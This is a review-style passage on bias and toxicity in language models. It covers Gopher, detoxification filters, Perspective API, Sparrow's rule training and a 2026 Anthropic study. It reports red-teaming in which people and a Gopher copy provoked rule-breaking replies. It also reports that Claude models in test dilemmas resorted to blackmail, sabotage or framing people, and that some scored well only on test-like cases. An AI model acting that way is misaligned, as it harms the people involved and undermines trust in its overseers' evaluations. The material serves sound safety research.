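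Another problem is that models react to almost any change in wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1% of the answers, so the gender-swap result alone is weak evidence of gender bias. When they reanalysed an earlier study of medical advice against a paraphrase baseline, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, and none of the five involved gender.

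The same method did find bias when Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3 models whether the subject of a biography was a professor or a nurse. Changing the subject from male to female consistently moved the models towards "nurse", though rarely far enough to change the answer. Yang and colleagues warn that a paraphrase can alter the meaning slightly, which makes their test conservative. The 2019 paper has no paraphrase baseline, so part of any single distance it reports, such as the 0.13, may reflect general sensitivity to wording.

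Small average effects can still matter where the stakes are high. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 9,346 emergency department cases. Of the models tested, Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1 tended most clearly to underrate the urgency of women's cases.

The 2019 paper treats gender as binary, noting this in a footnote with little justification. It leaves religion, ethnicity, age and combinations of attributes to future work.

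### Whether equal sentiment is the right goal

Equal sentiment is a sensible demand for the template "My friend from Syria told me that", but a strange one for another template, "I saw news about Syria today, and". Huang and colleagues avoid the question of when sentiment should be equal by saying that law or regulators might define fair behaviour, and that their method enforces whatever specification it is given. That is reasonable, but they still had to choose a goal for their experiments, and they chose equal sentiment for every country, occupation and name.

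Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that much of the field has made the same choice without examining it. A model that ignored all group differences could get a perfect score on 32 of the 37 fairness benchmarks they reviewed. Yet some differences are real, such as the US military draft applying only to men. Their own 16,000 questions include both cases where a model should distinguish between groups and cases where it should not. In tests on ten models, they found that existing methods for reducing bias can make models worse at recognising legitimate differences.

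These results may understate the models' knowledge. According to *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026), the models may default to equal treatment because it is the easier rule. Asking them to identify the relevant differences before making a decision improved results across ten models and four benchmarks.

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built the distinction into training. They took about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, labeled whether the difference should affect the answer, and applied their penalties only where it should not. They then trained a small Qwen3 model by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a separate reward model scores highly. Without a penalty, the answers became more helpful but also more unequal, partly because the reward model gave identical answers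 higher scores when the prompt described a white or male person.

Their results echo the 2019 comparison of penalties. Forcing the model's next-word probabilities to agree across a pair worked well on multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests, but in longer answers the model still inserted remarks about the user's race or gender. The best method compared the quality of the answers instead of their wording. It rewrote each answer for the other person so that the reward model could score both under the same prompt. Every penalty slowed the growth of bias, but none returned it to its starting level.

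### Sentiment, gender and dialect in Gopher

In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) applied the sentiment test to Gopher, a much larger model with 280 billion parameters, and to five smaller versions, the smallest with 44 million. The paper's contributions list credits Huang, with others, for coordinating the model analyses and for work on toxic generation, distributional bias, dialogue and the discussion section. It does not name him under toxicity classification or dialects.

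Rae and colleagues reused Huang's group fairness score and many of his prompts, and added race and religion as attributes. Because results varied so much between templates, they used about 30 templates per attribute with 100 continuations each, compared with 10 templates and 1,000 continuations each in the 2019 paper. The score showed no clear trend with model size.

Sentiment was notably low for some groups, including atheists, sheriffs, guards, and both Black and White people. English-language authors often leave "white" unstated and mention it mainly when race is the topic, so Gopher's text about "White" people contained words such as "racism" and "privilege". When the prompt named no race, the average sentiment was slightly positive. Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, found a related pattern in classifiers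 built from several model families, which misread neutral or positive sentences as negative more often when they contained the word "White". They suspect that the templates cause this, rather than hostility in the models, but have not proved it.

Syria also scored low, with words such as "flee" and "escape". Rae and colleagues go further than the 2019 paper by warning that forcing equal sentiment across countries "might erase historical and political context".

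To test gender and occupation, they gave the models prompts such as "The carpenter was a" and compared the probabilities of female and male words:

B = log(total probability of female words / total probability of male words).

A negative value means that the model leans towards men. Of 76 occupations, about 34% leaned towards women, with dietitian and receptionist among the strongest, and the rest leaned towards men, led by jobs such as carpenter and sheriff. "Doctor" and "scientist" were close to neutral. Bias fell slightly in larger models when the prompt used "was", but not when it used "is". The measured bias was also much smaller when the test used only the words "male" and "female" instead of a longer list including "mother" and "husband".

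Another test measured how well models identify which person a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The technician told the customer he had completed the repair." Accuracy rose from 53% for the smallest model to 71% for Gopher, but it was still considerably lower when the right answer went against a gender stereotype.

The dialect test measured how well a model handles a group's own language, which matters to the people who use the model as well as those it describes. Perplexity was higher on tweets in African American English than on tweets in White-aligned English at every model size. Larger models improved on both at about the same rate, so the gap did not close. This gap is a measured example of the "lower performance for some languages and groups" on the 2021 list of harms.

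### Toxicity, model size and the prompt

The team scored toxicity with Perspective API, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. They sampled 25 continuations for each of about 10,000 prompts taken from web text. The table shows how often at least one of a prompt's 25 continuations was toxic.

| Model | No prompt | Toxic prompt | Non-toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million parameters | 20% | 85% | 37% |
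| 1.4 billion | 19% | 91% | 44% |
| 7.1 billion | 13% | 87% | 36% |
| Gopher, 280 billion | 15% | 89% | 38% |
| 1.4 billion, trained on C4 | 12% | 87% | 37% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 42% | 92% | 48% |

In these figures, toxicity does not rise steadily with model size. The training data seems to matter more. The 1.4-billion-parameter model was less toxic when trained on C4, a public collection of filtered web pages, than when trained on DeepMind's own data. Gopher's unprompted text was on average slightly less toxic than its training data.

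Larger models matched the tone of their prompts more closely. As prompts became more toxic, the average toxicity of the continuations rose more steeply in larger models, though the effect of size levelled off at around 7 billion parameters. Larger models were also better at recognising toxic text. With 20 labelled examples in the prompt, Gopher ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one about 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It still performed well below specialised classifiers, and it tended to mark harmless text about Muslims as toxic.

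If larger models follow their prompts more closely, a polite prompt should reduce their toxicity more. Rae and colleagues tested this by placing a description of a "respectful, polite, and inclusive" assistant before each conversation. With this prompt, toxicity no longer rose with model size, and it tended to fall slightly except on the most toxic questions. The prompt did not reliably prevent harmful replies, however. In a parallel DeepMind study, another copy of Gopher generated questions designed to provoke the assistant, which responded with insults and discriminatory jokes. Its replies occasionally mentioned an instruction before violating it.

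## Reducing harmful output with toxicity filters and with Sparrow's rules

A polite prompt doesn't change the model. Huang and his colleagues also tried to reduce toxicity more directly, by changing a model's training data and by checking or steering its output. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues tested these measures on a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on C4, a collection of web text.

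### Filtering the data, filtering the output and steering the model

To filter the training data, the team scored C4's documents with Perspective API, removed those above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. Thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. Welbl and colleagues consider 0.7 to 0.9 an advisable threshold for moderating comments, so their filters also removed many documents that the classifier had not clearly identified as toxic.

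The output filter works after training. The model writes a continuation, and a separate classifier built on BERT scores its toxicity. If the score is below 0.01, the program returns the text. Otherwise the model tries again, up to four attempts in total, and if they all fail, the program returns the least toxic one. The team didn't filter with Perspective because they used it to evaluate the results.

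The third method, PPLM ("plug and play language models"), acts while the model is writing. A small classifier uses the hidden states, the internal numbers from which the model calculates the next word, to predict whether the text is toxic. PPLM then shifts the hidden states to lower the predicted toxicity. A penalty keeps the next-word probabilities close to their original values so that the text stays fluent.

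As in the Gopher test, the model wrote 25 continuations of each prompt. The prompts in this test came from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 openings taken from web text. The table shows how often at least one continuation of a prompt scored above 0.5 on Perspective.

| Measures | No prompt | Toxic prompt | Non-toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 87% | 44% |
| Training filter at 0.2 | 9% | 63% | 28% |
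| Training filter at 0.05 | 4% | 41% | 17% |
| Output filter | 1% | 31% | 5% |
| PPLM | 5% | 76% | 25% |
| Training filter at 0.2 and output filter | 1% | 16% | 2% |
| Training filter at 0.05 and output filter | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| Training filter at 0.05, output filter and PPLM | 0% | 8% | 1% |

The strictest training filter and the output filter together cut the figure for toxic prompts from 87% to 8%. Adding PPLM did not lower it further. With scores this low, most of the remaining texts flagged as toxic might be classifier errors, so the team asked people to read them.

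### What human raters found

The raters judged 300 continuations for each version of the model. At least three people, from a pool of 49, rated each text in the context of its prompt. Few filtered outputs had high toxicity scores, so the team oversampled those that did and weighted the ratings to compensate. Agreement between raters on the unfiltered model's text was 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The instructions left several cases open, including satire, quoted insults, rudeness towards Nazis and educational articles about sex. About 62% of the raters reported at some point that the task harmed their well-being more than similar work without toxic text.

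The raters judged that toxicity fell, and the versions with lower Perspective scores generally had lower human scores too. But after strong filtering, most of the texts that Perspective scored above 0.75 were false alarms. One described a beer with "a hint of spiciness" (0.90), and another advertised double bass lessons (0.95). Five of the seven such examples that Welbl and colleagues print contain a word beginning with the same four letters as an ethnic slur, which may have misled the classifier.

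If a filter works, the share of false alarms among the texts still flagged should grow. Suppose a classifier flags 100 texts, of which 90 are toxic and 10 are harmless. If the filter removes 85 of the toxic texts and none of the harmless ones, two thirds of the remaining flags are wrong, although the classifier is no worse than before. Developers who keep optimising the toxicity score from that point are mostly removing harmless text.

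Much of that text may be about minorities. Among the strictest-filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay", compared with 4.1% before filtering. One of the researchers read 50 of these outputs and judged 34% toxic, 32% harmless and 34% unclear.

### What the filters cost

Strict filtering of the training data also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. On LAMBADA, a test that requires a model to use distant context, accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. An unfiltered model less than a third of the size scored 41.9%. The mildest filter lowered accuracy only to 48.5%, and combining it with the output filter still cut the toxic-prompt figure to 16%. Stricter filtering lowered that figure by only a few more points, with a much larger loss of accuracy.

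Some of the lost predictive ability was intended. The strictest filter raised the loss by 34% on the documents that Perspective rated most toxic, but also by 7% on the least toxic ones. The raters nevertheless found the filtered models' text about as grammatical, comprehensible and consistent with the prompt as before.

Filtering the training data harmed the model's predictions more for some groups than for others. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414. After training on filtered data, it predicted the sentences about female actors less well than those about male actors. Among ethnic groups, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase afterward. Loss also rose more for tweets in African American English, which the model already predicted poorly, than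 for tweets in White-aligned English. Perspective scored 27.9% of the African American English tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the White-aligned tweets. This bias is why the 2021 harms report warned about such filters.

The classifier's bias also distorts measurements of progress. When the team used tweets as prompts, Perspective scored the most strictly filtered model's replies to African American English as more toxic than its replies to White-aligned English. Human raters found similar levels of toxicity for both dialects, but they judged only 100 samples per dialect for each model, too few to rule out a small difference.

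Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, independently found the same pattern in GPT-2. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on non-toxic tweets in White-aligned English, but by 4.3 on non-toxic tweets that mentioned minority identities. Another method, GeDi, combines the model's predictions with those of a second model trained on non-toxic text. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English before detoxification, and almost 400 times as high at GeDi's strongest setting. Crowdworkers also found that the detoxified models strayed off topic more often when prompted in African American English.

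Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labels. Annotators unfamiliar with African American English misjudge it as toxic, and many genuinely toxic comments attack minorities, so classifiers learn to associate the names of these groups with abuse. This explanation also fits the DeepMind results, but the two studies are not fully independent evidence because both relied on classifiers trained on data from Jigsaw, Perspective's developer. A less biased classifier might do less damage, and Welbl and colleagues do not consider the trade-off unavoidable.

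### Why a small loss gap does not show low bias

A developer might conclude from a small increase in loss that a filter has barely affected a group. Welbl and colleagues prove that this inference is unsafe. Suppose an output filter accepts all unflagged text, accepts flagged text with probability ε, and makes the model try again after each rejection. The filtered system then produces any given document with at least ε times its original probability. Taking the negative logarithm and dividing by n, the number of word pieces in the document, gives

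increase in loss ≤ −ln(ε)/n.

With ε = 0.01 and n = 100, the limit is 4.605/100, or about 0.046. If a classifier were so biased that it flagged every text mentioning an actress, the system would write about actresses roughly a hundred times less often, but its loss on text about them would rise by at most 0.046. This is because rejection lowers a document's probability only once, and the loss averages that reduction over all the document's word pieces.

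A large gap is therefore evidence of bias, but a small gap doesn't indicate fairness. The proof applies only to output filters, though Welbl and colleagues expect a similar problem when developers filter the training data. Someone has to read samples of a system's text to find out whether it still writes about a group.

### The end of Perspective API

Perspective will be available for such studies only until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, which offers no direct help with migration. Jigsaw stopped accepting new usage requests after February.

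Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 61 used it to help evaluate language models and 29 to help filter their training data. Hartmann and colleagues object most to using it for both, because a model that has picked up Perspective's errors in training will then score well on a test that contains the same errors. The detoxification study used Perspective for both, but it also collected human ratings, which exposed the problem.

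Welbl and colleagues treat Perspective's scores as calibrated probabilities that a text is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set of texts that was half toxic. Toxicity is far rarer in real text. Only 0.6% of C4 documents score 0.5 or more, so a high score on such text probably overstates the chance that it is toxic, and even more so after filtering.

Jigsaw also retrained the classifier without keeping earlier versions available. When other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%. The 87% and 8% figures can still be fairly compared with each other because they come from one study, but not with scores from another year. After the shutdown, researchers will not be able to rescore old outputs. Hartmann and colleagues have therefore published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts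 from 77 datasets as a fixed reference.

No single tool has replaced Perspective. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data, so it shares Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service is free and sorts text into 13 categories, but the company can change the underlying model, which would recreate the problem Perspective had. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which have downloadable weights, take a written policy along with the text to classify. This makes the definition of harm explicit, but results depend on who wrote the policy and whether they recorded the exact wording. Hartmann and colleagues compared these tools without testing their accuracy. They recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open-weight classifiers reported alongside them. They also caution that Perspective's faults are unusually well known because Jigsaw published so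 much about it, and that closed competitors could be worse.

### How DeepMind trained Sparrow to follow rules

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes Sparrow, which answers questions and can search the web with Google. DeepMind wrote 23 rules in ordinary language to define acceptable behaviour for it. Some forbid harms such as threats, insults and dangerous advice, or forbid Sparrow from claiming to be human. Others concern helpfulness and correctness.

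The rules make human feedback more specific. If a rater only marks a reply as bad, the training program cannot tell whether it was rude, false or off topic. Sparrow's raters judged each rule separately. Training combined two kinds of human judgement:

- Participants saw several replies to the same question, some with evidence from a web search and some without, and chose the one they liked most. A preference model learned to predict these choices, including when an answer ought to come with evidence.
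- Participants also tried to trick Sparrow into breaking a rule. From these conversations, a rule model learned to estimate whether a reply breaks a given rule.

Both models then scored Sparrow's replies during reinforcement learning. Participants' tests of the improved versions supplied new examples for the next round. Each score partly offsets the other's weaknesses. For example, a chatbot that refused every request would break few rules, but people would rarely prefer its answers.

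The paper's contributions list credits Huang with work on reinforcement learning, the bias analyses and exploratory experiments.

### How well Sparrow followed them

According to DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022), Sparrow gave a plausible answer and supported it with evidence 78% of the time when participants asked a factual question. The figure in the Sparrow paper is narrower because it covers only answers that Sparrow presented with evidence. Participants judged whether an answer was plausible and whether the quoted source supported it, not whether it was true, so an answer that faithfully quoted an unreliable website could pass.

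When participants tried to make Sparrow break its rules, they succeeded 8% of the time. The original dialogue model broke them about three times as often. Ordinary users should see violations less often because they aren't trying to cause them, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%.

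Rule training did not remove statistical bias, and some of the stereotyping the team measured increased after reinforcement learning. One plausible reason is that raters judge one conversation at a time, while this kind of bias, like the sentiment gap between bakers and accountants, shows up only across many conversations. A reply that assumes a nurse is a woman may break no rule when read on its own.

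DeepMind did not release Sparrow to the public. In VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*, Geoffrey Irving, a DeepMind safety researcher and co-author of the paper, explained that the system had "a lot of biases and flaws of other types". In the same article, Eugenio Zuccarelli, a data scientist at CVS Health and MIT Media Lab, said that raters disagree about what is offensive, so their biases can enter the training data. He also said that a fixed list of rules will miss rare or sensitive cases and go out of date.

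Irving expected that a larger system would need a hierarchy of rules, with a few general ones and much more detail about particular cases. He also thought that DeepMind's researchers should not choose the rules alone. DeepMind called the 23 rules preliminary and wanted input from outside experts and affected groups. Neither a hierarchy nor outside input would settle the more basic question of whether a model that has learned to obey rules in one kind of conversation will obey them in others.

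### From rules to reasons

By 2026 Anthropic was training its Claude models on a "constitution", a document on how Claude should act and why. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of doing this. They tested older Claude models in fictional dilemmas where the model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime.

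The first, obvious remedy was to train on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to misbehave in very similar dilemmas. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1%.

A quite different dataset worked as well with about 3 million tokens (pieces of text) as the test-like examples had with 85 million. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the model never has to act for itself. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated audit. When the data was prepared, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution, and without this step misbehaviour stayed at 19%. Here a model did much of the work of judging answers against rules, which people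 had done in Sparrow's training.

Training on cases like the test can produce a good score without improving behavior much elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such cases, almost never used blackmail in the test. In situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

This is a reason for caution about Sparrow's 8%, because the people who measured it used the same kind of probing that had supplied the training data. The comparison is only suggestive, since Kutasov and colleagues studied agents that act on their own, mostly trained them on example answers instead of by reinforcement learning, and worked with one company's models. They also found that training on documents about the constitution improved behaviour, and that reinforcement learning afterwards improved it further.
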